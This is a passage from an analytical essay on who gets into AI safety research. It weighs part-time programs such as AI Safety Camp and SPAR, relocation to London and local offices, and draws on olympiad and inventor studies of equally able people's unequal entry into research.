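The organisers also commissioned Arb Research to study their alumni. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates how many participants became safety researchers but wouldn't have without the camp. Two of the firm's directors had attended the camp, though a colleague led the investigation.

Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for careers to have developed. Of these, 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb then removed anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp plausibly changed.

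Arb also surveyed alumni. Of the 24 who replied, 4 thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and 8 thought it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

These figures don't measure the camp's effect. People who spend 130 hours on a safety project already want to enter the field, and some of the 8 would have published without the camp, perhaps after joining a different program. Excluding people with research experience doesn't solve this, because a determined beginner can also find another way in. On the other hand, counting publications misses anyone who went into engineering or policy. The sample is also small, so even if the camp caused all 8 to publish, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4%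 to 15%.

The estimate at least suggests that the program is cheap. Arb put the cost of a camp for 100 people at $60,000 to $300,000, and its middle estimates come to $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. It compared this with the $53,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid people to build their skills.

But the camp is cheap for donors partly because it gets most of its participants' time free, whereas the fund paid for people's time. At today's hours, 100 participants contribute 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 for each new researcher. At an invented value of $30 an hour, that time is worth $39,000–78,000 per new researcher, on top of what donors spend. Many participants enjoy the work and learn from it, so not all of this is a loss.

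### SPAR

SPAR is now far larger than AI Safety Camp. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, most of them requiring 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. The mentors came from many organizations, including Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and MIT. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many successful mentees have had none.

SPAR has become much harder to get into. Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, received 6,000 applications for the latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to take well over 500 people, or about one applicant in ten, compared with roughly one in six before. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weaker, but the number of strong ones has grown too. The program is part-time and unpaid, yet it is now nearly as selective as some of the paid fellowships it prepares people for.

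On its 2025 website, SPAR told mentees to assume they would not be paid. Kairos' 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, mentioned stipends for mentees as one of several possible improvements. Lack of money may not be the obstacle, since Coefficient Giving has granted Kairos $50 million for two years. Paying 500 mentees per round $1,000 each, the amount AI Safety Camp tries to pay, would cost $1 million a year for two rounds, or 4% of the grant's yearly value.

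Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos has trained more than 1,000 people, so the share is under 8%, though many finished too recently to have found a job. Kairos believes a large fraction of the 80 got their jobs mainly because of its programs. It bases this partly on the fact that many had taken part in no other programs, which is suggestive, but there is no comparison group.

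SPAR could create a comparison group fairly easily. Mentors choose their own mentees, and SPAR tells applicants that the difference between those accepted and those rejected can be small. If each mentor recorded the last person they accepted and the first they turned down, Kairos could compare the two groups a few years later. Detecting a difference between, say, 10% and 5% in the share who become researchers would take about 430 pairs. SPAR could collect that many in less than two years, while AI Safety Camp, with around 30 projects a year, would need 14.

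### Spare time as a filter

Part-time programs remove the need for savings, but they require free evenings. As a rough illustration with invented figures, a person who is awake 112 hours a week might spend 30 of them on meals, washing and housework. Including the commute, an ordinary full-time job takes another 45 hours and leaves 37 free, while a 60-hour job takes 65 and leaves 17. People who look after someone else have less.

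| | Free hours a week | Share taken by a 10-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job, no dependants | 37 | 27% |
| 60-hour job, no dependants | 17 | 59% |
| Full-time job and 30 hours of care | 7 | 143% |

The carer could do the project only by sleeping less. Some SPAR projects need only 5 hours a week, which would just about fit. But a carer's free hours are often short stretches late at night, and team meetings happen at fixed times that may suit someone on another continent rather than the carer.

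The part-time route reaches some people who lack the savings to go unpaid, because people short of money aren't always short of time. A student may have free evenings but no savings, while a senior engineer with a demanding job may have two years of savings but no free evenings. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally able people, 400 could go six months without pay and 500 could spare 10 hours a week. If having savings is unrelated to having time, 700 people can use at least one of the routes. If everyone with savings also has the time, only 500 can. In both cases, the routes leave out people with neither savings nor time, such as a parent on an ordinary salary.

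Free time can also make up for a lack of ability, just as savings can. SPAR has no official limit on how many projects a mentee may take on, and its organisers step in only when they notice that someone's projects total more than 30 hours a week. Over three months, a mentee working 30 hours a week puts in about 390 hours, compared with 65 for one working 5 hours a week. A fellowship that later compares their results will see six times as much work from the first mentee.

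Some people treat these part-time programs as full-time. One former participant said in a comment on Arb's assessment that they had just left a job when the camp began. They spent four months studying and working on their camp project, and then got into MATS. The program made those months more productive, but the participant still had to live without a salary.

A small stipend won't cover much time off from a well-paid job. It could help a carer, since $1,000 pays for 50 hours of childcare at $20 an hour, but that is less than half the hours a camp project requires. Programs that pay properly are usually full-time. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026), for example, is entirely remote and pays $12,000 for eight weeks. It had six places and suits someone who can leave their job but can't move to another city.

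### London

Someone who can move but doesn't want to live in California, or can't get an American visa, will probably look at London. Organisations there employ about 120 technical safety staff, by the rough count from McAleese's list.

A newcomer can go through most of the pipeline without leaving London. ARENA teaches the technical skills there, and LASR Labs, MATS and GovAI offer paid placements. LASR Labs works from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for people in the field, which gives trainees some of the contact with possible employers and referees that they would otherwise go to Berkeley for. When LASR Labs announced its summer 2026 program, it reported that 90% of earlier participants had gone on to work in AI safety or security, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute or Apollo Research. LASR is selective, so many of them would probably have found such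 work anyway.

LASR paid £11,000 for 13 weeks in summer 2026 and has since raised this to £15,000, or £5,000 a month. MATS's new residency, for more experienced people, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Residents can choose London, Berkeley or Washington, and have to be in a MATS office only a third of the time.

British visas are in some ways easier than American ones. The Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from a licensed employer, but two others don't. Recent graduates of certain highly ranked foreign universities can come for two years on a High Potential Individual visa, and researchers with a strong record can apply for a Global Talent visa. On all three, a partner can come too and take almost any job, whereas limits on partners' work are one of the worst problems for couples moving to the United States.

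These visas still cost money before any pay arrives. Applicants pay a health charge of more than £1,000 a year for each adult in advance, so a couple coming for two years needs over £4,000 on top of visa fees, flights and a deposit. The university list also favours people who had the money or luck to attend a famous institution, whatever they have done since.

London isn't always the last move. Anthropic offers its fellowship there, but most of its full-time research jobs require relocation to San Francisco.

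### Lower-income countries

Remote programs reach people in far more countries than the fellowships could, because the fellowships ask people to move. SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees in 55 countries, according to Kairos. Stipends also go further in poorer countries. A programmer who earns $5 an hour would have to work 200 hours to make the $1,000 that AI Safety Camp pays for a 130-hour project. Giving priority to team members in poorer countries is probably the best use of a small budget, provided the money can reach them.

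Some programs are local, such as ILINA in Nairobi, which trains African researchers in AI governance. Its founder is the constitutional lawyer Cecil Abungu, whose path to running it included studying in England for a Cambridge PhD that Coefficient Giving helped to pay for.

Much less is known about what happens to participants afterwards. AI Safety Camp lists its alumni's jobs by employer, and Kairos gives only a total, so neither shows whether a mentee in Lagos is as likely to find a job as one in London. If mentees in Lagos are equally able but much less likely to be hired, the program has removed one filter, but they still face another when they apply for jobs, after giving up several months of evenings.

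### The proposal for more local offices

One way to give people some of the benefits of a hub without requiring them to move is to open offices where they live. The 2026 proposal that named Denver, Atlanta and five other cities recommends a shared office in each to build up local AI safety work. Each office would house independent researchers, students, new organisations and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere, and would host events for people considering a career change.

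The proposal's main argument is that offices in other cities would give more people access to the field. A 40-year-old engineer in Denver with a mortgage and children at school may never move to Berkeley, but could go to an office across town. The same is true of someone who wants to start an organisation and needs people nearby who take the idea seriously. The proposal also argues that more centres would make the field's thinking more varied, citing the different priorities of the British and Californian groups.

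Its author raises four objections, one of which is that few people could run such an office well and most of them are already doing something important. This objection may be the hardest to answer, because Kairos argues that generalists who can organise and manage have become scarcer than researchers.

Another problem is that an office needs people to fill it, but people gather only once there is an office. If 300 people in the field worked remotely and were spread evenly across 30 cities, each city would have ten, and perhaps half of them would rather work at home. A commenter suggested waiting for different amounts of momentum in different places before opening a hub, and thought that Boston was overdue for one while Seattle should come later.

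Cost matters less because the field has plenty of money at the moment, but the cost per user depends heavily on how full the office is. With invented figures of $150,000 a year for rent and $250,000 for two staff, an office would cost $20,000 per regular user if it had 20 of them, and $80,000 if it had five, which is enough to fund a year's career transition grant. Renting a few desks in an ordinary shared office would be a cheaper start. Kairos already offers optional coworking space to its remote staff outside the main hubs.

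New offices could also draw people away from the existing hubs, where they might do better work, but this applies only to people who would otherwise have moved. If a Denver office brings in seven people who could never have moved and keeps three who would have gone to Berkeley, the field gains seven researchers and loses whatever extra the three would have produced in Berkeley. Even if living there would have made them 20% more productive, the loss is less than one researcher's work. As with the hub itself, this conclusion changes if the number of jobs is fixed.

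A bigger difficulty is that an office doesn't provide a job. The engineer in Denver would have a desk and people to work alongside, but would still need a local employer, a grant, or a distant employer willing to hire a stranger. An office is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes with money or with an organisation that is already hiring. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants and computing together with office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to projects whose members want to be there in person. The Berlin office is the more useful addition because San Francisco already had plenty of offices.

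### Whether people still have to move

No program seems to publish where its participants lived when they applied and where they worked afterwards. The best substitute is AI Safety Camp's list of known alumni positions, which has 29 jobs, excluding founders, interns and contractors. At least 17 are with organisations based in London, Oxford or the Bay Area, including four at Apollo Research and three at Conjecture, both in London. Some of those alumni may have lived there already, and others may work remotely. The other 12 jobs are mostly with smaller groups, several of which have staff in many countries.

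Individual accounts are similar. Marcel Mir came to the camp straight from a law degree, worked on a project about European copyright rules, and was about to move to Brussels for a policy job. Chris Leong led a camp project and then won a place on a fellowship that meets in Cambridge. The former participant who went on to MATS later became an independent researcher living on grants, who can work from anywhere while the grants last.

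Kairos itself has come to rely more on meeting people in person. It considers short in-person workshops the best method it knows for getting people who already understand AI safety to switch to it full-time, and planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. A workshop is much easier to attend than a three-month fellowship. But Kairos has also noticed that its most promising participants now switch much faster, partly because more of them are leaving university or well-paid jobs to study full-time, which requires savings or family support.

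Moving seems less necessary for work other than research. Kairos hires remotely for most of its jobs running programs, although it pays more in the main hubs. Senior posts start at $140,000 to $195,000 and go up to $270,000 in the Bay Area.

On this evidence, remote programs are mainly a cheap first step towards a job in one of a few cities, with some exceptions in small organisations and independent research. They are useful because people can find out whether they are good at research before risking their savings on a move, but they do much less for people who will never be able to move.

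Kairos may soon be able to test this properly. It is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which programs and employers share information about participants who agree. If the database recorded where people live and whether they are willing to move, anyone could compare how often equally rated people in Berkeley and Denver get hired. It might also narrow any hiring gap, since an employer could find the engineer in Denver without knowing anyone who had met them.

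## Equal ability, unequal entry: evidence from olympiad medallists and inventors

Nobody has published a comparison of equally able would-be alignment researchers who differ in wealth or in where they live. Economists have made such comparisons for mathematicians and inventors, using scores from a test people took when they were young and checking what they went on to do.

### The same score in different countries

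The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students. Each country sends up to six, who work alone on six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They looked up each name in a database of mathematics doctorates and another of publication and citation counts. Because they started from a list of teenage contestants, their sample includes people who later gave up mathematics.

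The score, which averaged 16 out of 42, is a fairly good stand-in for mathematical ability. Each extra point was associated with about a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and with 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programs.

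The table shows how far participants from poorer countries fell behind those from high-income countries who had the same score and competed in the same year.

| Country's income group | Mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper middle | 4 percentage points lower | 8% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Lower middle | 10 percentage points lower | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Low | 15 percentage points lower | 29% fewer | 43% fewer |

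About 26% of olympiad participants from high-income countries earned a mathematics doctorate. Participants from low-income countries with the same score had about an 11% chance. They would have needed an estimated 14 more points, a third of the maximum, to close the gap. The true figure is probably lower, because luck affects any single exam and makes the effect of scores look smaller than the effect of ability.

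Agarwal and Gaule report the gaps for low-income countries as 34% for publications and 56% for citations. Those figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small, so the table converts them to percentages. The converted figures are still approximate, because many participants published no mathematics and the calculation adds one to everyone's count.

Barriers may not explain the whole gap. Students in poorer countries may enter the competition mainly to get into a good university, or may train harder for it, so the same score could reflect less interest in mathematics or less talent. But rich countries generally have better training camps and materials, which would make the same score reflect more talent in a student from a poorer country.

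Others may have preferred different careers. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the jobs of the 2,272 medallists. Those from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to work in academic mathematics, and no more likely to be academics in another subject. They were slightly more likely to have a visible job in industry, but that difference could be due to chance. By subtraction, they were about 8 points more likely to have no online profile. Some of them may be running businesses or ministries, so the data can't show that the talent mathematics lost went to waste.

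The data also cannot show why it lost them. In *The Economics of Talent* (2025), an issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, Agarwal suggests only that "perhaps" they lacked access to top universities, or to institutional support and global networks.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) found a smaller gap. It traced the 100 best scorers in each of five science olympiads held in 2000. Of those from high-income countries, 64% earned a doctorate, compared with 59% from upper-middle-income countries and 53% from poorer ones. The gap may be smaller because the study counts doctorates in every subject, so a mathematician who became a physicist still counts. It may also be smaller because the study covers only the very best scorers, who may overcome obstacles more often. The first explanation is more likely, since the earlier study found a gap at every level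 of score. However, the newer sample covers only one year's competitors, and its figures are noisy.

### Medallists who moved abroad

Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, compared medallists who left their country with those who had the same score and stayed. They defined migrants as medallists who in 2016 worked outside the country they had represented. The table gives migrants' publications, weighted by citations, as a multiple of those of medallists who stayed. The last column comes from the team's slides, *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021).

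| Moved to | All medallists | Academic mathematicians only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.2 times | 3.8 times |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 times | 1.0 times |
| Other countries | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

The middle column overstates the benefit of moving. The researchers could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed the rest had stayed at home. Successful mathematicians are easy to find online, so the untraced medallists had probably published little, and counting them as stayers lowers the stayers' average. The job data have the same problem. Migrants to the United States appear more likely than stayers to work in academia, finance and IT, largely because so many supposed stayers have no recorded job.

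The last column mostly avoids this problem because academics are easy to trace. In that column, the advantage of moving to Britain disappears, while the advantage of moving to America shrinks but remains large. In the published version, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) also attribute most of the American advantage to academics being more productive there, and less of it to migrants being more likely to become academics.

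But people who move to the United States are probably more ambitious about research than equally talented people who stay, and American universities admit students on much more than olympiad scores. Fulbright scholars who had to leave the United States after their studies are more informative, because they had no choice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Kahn and MacGarvie, which found that these scholars produced 35–44% less than matched students from the same programs, so the matched students produced 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. That is a big effect, but less than half of the 3.8 in the table.

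Moving doesn't seem to close the gap between countries either. According to the estimates in the slides, medallists who migrated from developing countries produced less than half as much as migrants from richer countries who had the same olympiad score. Part of the cause may date from before they left, or they may have moved to weaker universities.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if every olympiad participant who dreamed of studying in the United States could do so, the group's scientific output would rise by 42%. This assumes that moving causes the whole difference between migrants and stayers. The same calculation gives 12–17% if it uses the Fulbright figures instead and assumes no gain from moving anywhere else. The calculation also assumes that newcomers don't take places from anyone, but talented Russian mathematicians who arrived after the collapse of the Soviet Union displaced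 some American ones.

### Money as the reason for staying

In 2019 the same team surveyed 610 people, most of whom had competed in the previous ten years. Among those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the United States, and 25% did. Only 11% wanted to study in their home country, but 51% did.

Of the survey respondents from developing countries who hadn't applied to American universities, 57% said the cost of tuition or living was a very important reason. At most 15% said the same of the immigration climate. Respondents also chose between hypothetical offers, such as an unfunded place at Cambridge and a fully funded one at Manchester. Those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely than the others to take the funded place.

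People don't always do what they say they would, and the survey underrepresented South Asia, which accounted for 1% of respondents but 4% of recent competitors. Still, these are some of the most sought-after students in the world. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruits them with funded places, and many still didn't apply. In interviews, the researchers found that money mattered most when students were deciding whether to apply. Like the people who never apply to MATS, those who didn't apply don't appear in any admissions office's files.

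### What happened when training was free

If cost and distance keep able people out, free online training ought to help them. Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, tested this with 620 gifted students in 44 countries, nominated by national olympiad organisations. They gave a random half free places on an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The others got an equivalent e-book and a study plan. Any student could win $500 by finishing in the top third of a final exam.

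Students with a place on the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on average, a small gain. About half of them hardly took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of 0.66 standard deviations for the fully engaged students.

The course helped students more if they already scored higher, or if they lived in capital cities or in countries with a strong tradition of advanced mathematics, so it didn't help disadvantaged students catch up. The information researchers had about students beforehand explained only about 10% of the differences in engagement.

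This is close to a barrier test, since it removed the cost of good teaching and changed little else. Students still needed free time, a quiet room and encouragement from people nearby, so low engagement doesn't prove low motivation. ARENA already publishes its materials, so a self-taught engineer in Bangalore is in roughly the same position as the students who got the e-book. An online course with a teacher would probably help that engineer somewhat, but people with more support around them might gain more.

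### Inventors and their parents' income

Gaps within one country can be larger than the gaps between countries in the olympiad data. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families.

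To find out how much of this reflected ability, Bell and colleagues used mathematics scores from New York City schools. Scores at about age eight predicted fairly well who would later hold a patent, but they accounted for less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Scores at about age thirteen accounted for roughly half. Poorer children had fallen behind between those ages, so comparing people with equal scores at thirteen understates the disadvantage of growing up poorer. The same would be true of any test taken after money has helped some people prepare.

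Agarwal and Gaule suggest that their own gap is so much smaller because olympiad participants have already overcome many obstacles by the time they receive a score, and because exceptionally talented people are the most likely to overcome the rest. People who apply to MATS have come through a similar selection, so a comparison among them would probably understate how many able people the field misses.

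Bell and colleagues found that children from poorer families were as rare among inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general. This suggests that barriers keep out strong candidates as well as marginal ones. If barriers had stopped only weaker candidates, children from poorer families should have made up a larger share of the highly cited inventors than of inventors overall.

Where children grew up mattered too. Those born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors if they moved when young. They also tended to patent in the same technologies as the inventors around them, and girls were influenced by the women who patented nearby but not by the men. These patterns suggest that children were copying, or getting help from, people they knew, since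 better schools or richer parents would presumably raise a child's chances in every technology.

### Professors and their parents' education

Morgan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,204 US professors in eight disciplines for *Socioeconomic Roots of Academic Faculty*. The professors were about 25 times as likely as the general public to have a parent with a PhD, and the typical income of their childhood households was about 24% higher. The share with a PhD parent was nearly twice as high at the most prestigious universities as elsewhere.

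Researchers often use parents' education as a proxy for how well off a family was. *SDSS-IV from 2014 to 2016* (2023), a survey of a large astronomy collaboration, does this. But in Morgan's data, the difference in education is much larger (25-fold) than the difference in income (24%), so money can't be the main thing that professors' parents passed on. These parents could explain what a PhD involves, which programs were good, and how to approach a supervisor.

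Morgan and colleagues had no test scores for the people they studied, so inherited ability or a shared taste for research may explain some of the difference. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about equal ability than the olympiad and inventor studies.

### What carries over to alignment research

Alignment organisations cannot safely assume that very able people always find a way into the field. The olympiad participants had proved their talent in competition, and their national organisations knew who they were, yet they entered mathematics at very different rates.

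The gap isn't necessarily the same size in alignment as in mathematics. Becoming a mathematician takes a degree, a doctorate and usually several jobs, and a disadvantage can grow at each step. Moving into alignment takes about a year, and most programs don't require a PhD. The field also pays some people to look for overlooked talent, and AI Safety Camp gives stipends first to participants in poorer countries. Academic mathematics in the 1980s and 1990s had few such efforts, so alignment may well do better. But earlier disadvantages still affect who enters the field. If most people who win paid fellowships already have a paper at a leading conference, as the *Roadmap* suggests, universities have already done much of the selecting.

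The gain from migrating is the finding that applies least to AI safety. Medallists who moved to the United States often got a degree, a supervisor and a career there. A fellow who spends 12 weeks in Berkeley gets much less, and an engineer who moves there from London is leaving a city with plenty of alignment researchers. The studies of research clusters are a better guide to that move, and they suggest a far smaller gain. The Fulbright result is more relevant to researchers from countries with few universities or employers in the field. It is also a reason to worry about what some fellows on J-1 visas lose by having to go home for two years afterwards.

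The survey's finding about money applies quite directly to alignment, except that the cost comes earlier. A student who turned down Stanford was avoiding four years of fees, while an aspiring alignment researcher faces unpaid months of preparation before a fellowship. To reach people put off by that cost, a fellowship would have to offer them money before they applied, or make clear that they didn't need the preparation.

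Alignment research is so new that hardly anyone grew up near an alignment researcher, so the field has no exact equivalent to growing up near inventors. Adults can still be influenced by the people they meet, but a programmer in Alabama may never have met anyone who does this work for a living. Free courses and local groups address this lack of contact more cheaply than grants do. Few alignment researchers probably had parents in the field, but newcomers with friends in it can get the kind of advice that professors' children got at home.

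### An equivalent study of alignment applicants

MATS, or any program with a large pool of applicants, could run a similar study. It would record each applicant's score and ask how many months they could live without pay, whether they have dependants, where they live and which countries they can work in. Someone outside the admissions team should hold the answers, so that nobody suspects they affect the decision. Two or three years later, researchers would look up every applicant, including those rejected, and compare people with equal scores but different savings or home countries.

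Enough people apply to make this comparison possible. It would need about 430 people in each group, like the one SPAR could run. If half of MATS's 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 had answered the questions, there would have been about 550 people with above-median savings and 550 with below-median savings. Few countries would have enough applicants for a separate analysis, but researchers could group countries by income, as the olympiad study did. They should report people they can't find as missing rather than assume those people left the field.

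The follow-up should measure more than whether people got jobs. For example, independent reviewers could judge samples of their research without knowing who wrote them. People who left should also be asked whether they ran out of money, got a better offer or found they disliked research, because the olympiad data couldn't distinguish between these reasons.

Savings may already have raised a person's admission score, a weakness it shares with the later school tests in New York. The study should therefore also use an earlier measure, such as results in a university entrance exam or a programming contest. Suppose (with invented figures) that among people with equal exam results, 10% of those with savings and 5% of those without become alignment researchers, but that among people with equal MATS scores, 10% and 8% do. Then about three points of the five-point gap came from savings helping people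 to earn a higher MATS score, and two from what happened afterwards.

This would still leave out people who never applied. To include them, researchers could start from the olympiad lists, which are public and cover some people who went into AI. Agarwal and colleagues point out that OpenAI's founding team had three former olympiad participants. Between 2009 and 2018, 5,666 people took part in the IMO. If 1% of them had since entered alignment research, those 57 people would be just enough to distinguish a twofold gap between richer and poorer countries from chance. Detecting a smaller gap would also require the physics and informatics lists.

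People with savings differ from people without them in other ways, so only an experiment could establish that money caused the gap. In summer 2026, about 680 people reached the MATS mentors without getting an offer. If half of them lack savings, three such cohorts a year would supply about 1,000 people without savings, or somewhat fewer because some apply more than once. A funder could choose 430 of these people at random, pay each $5,000 a month for six months, and follow another 430 who got nothing. This would cost about $13 million, less than 1% of what the field's main funders expect to spend in 2026, and much of the money would fund research that might be useful anyway.
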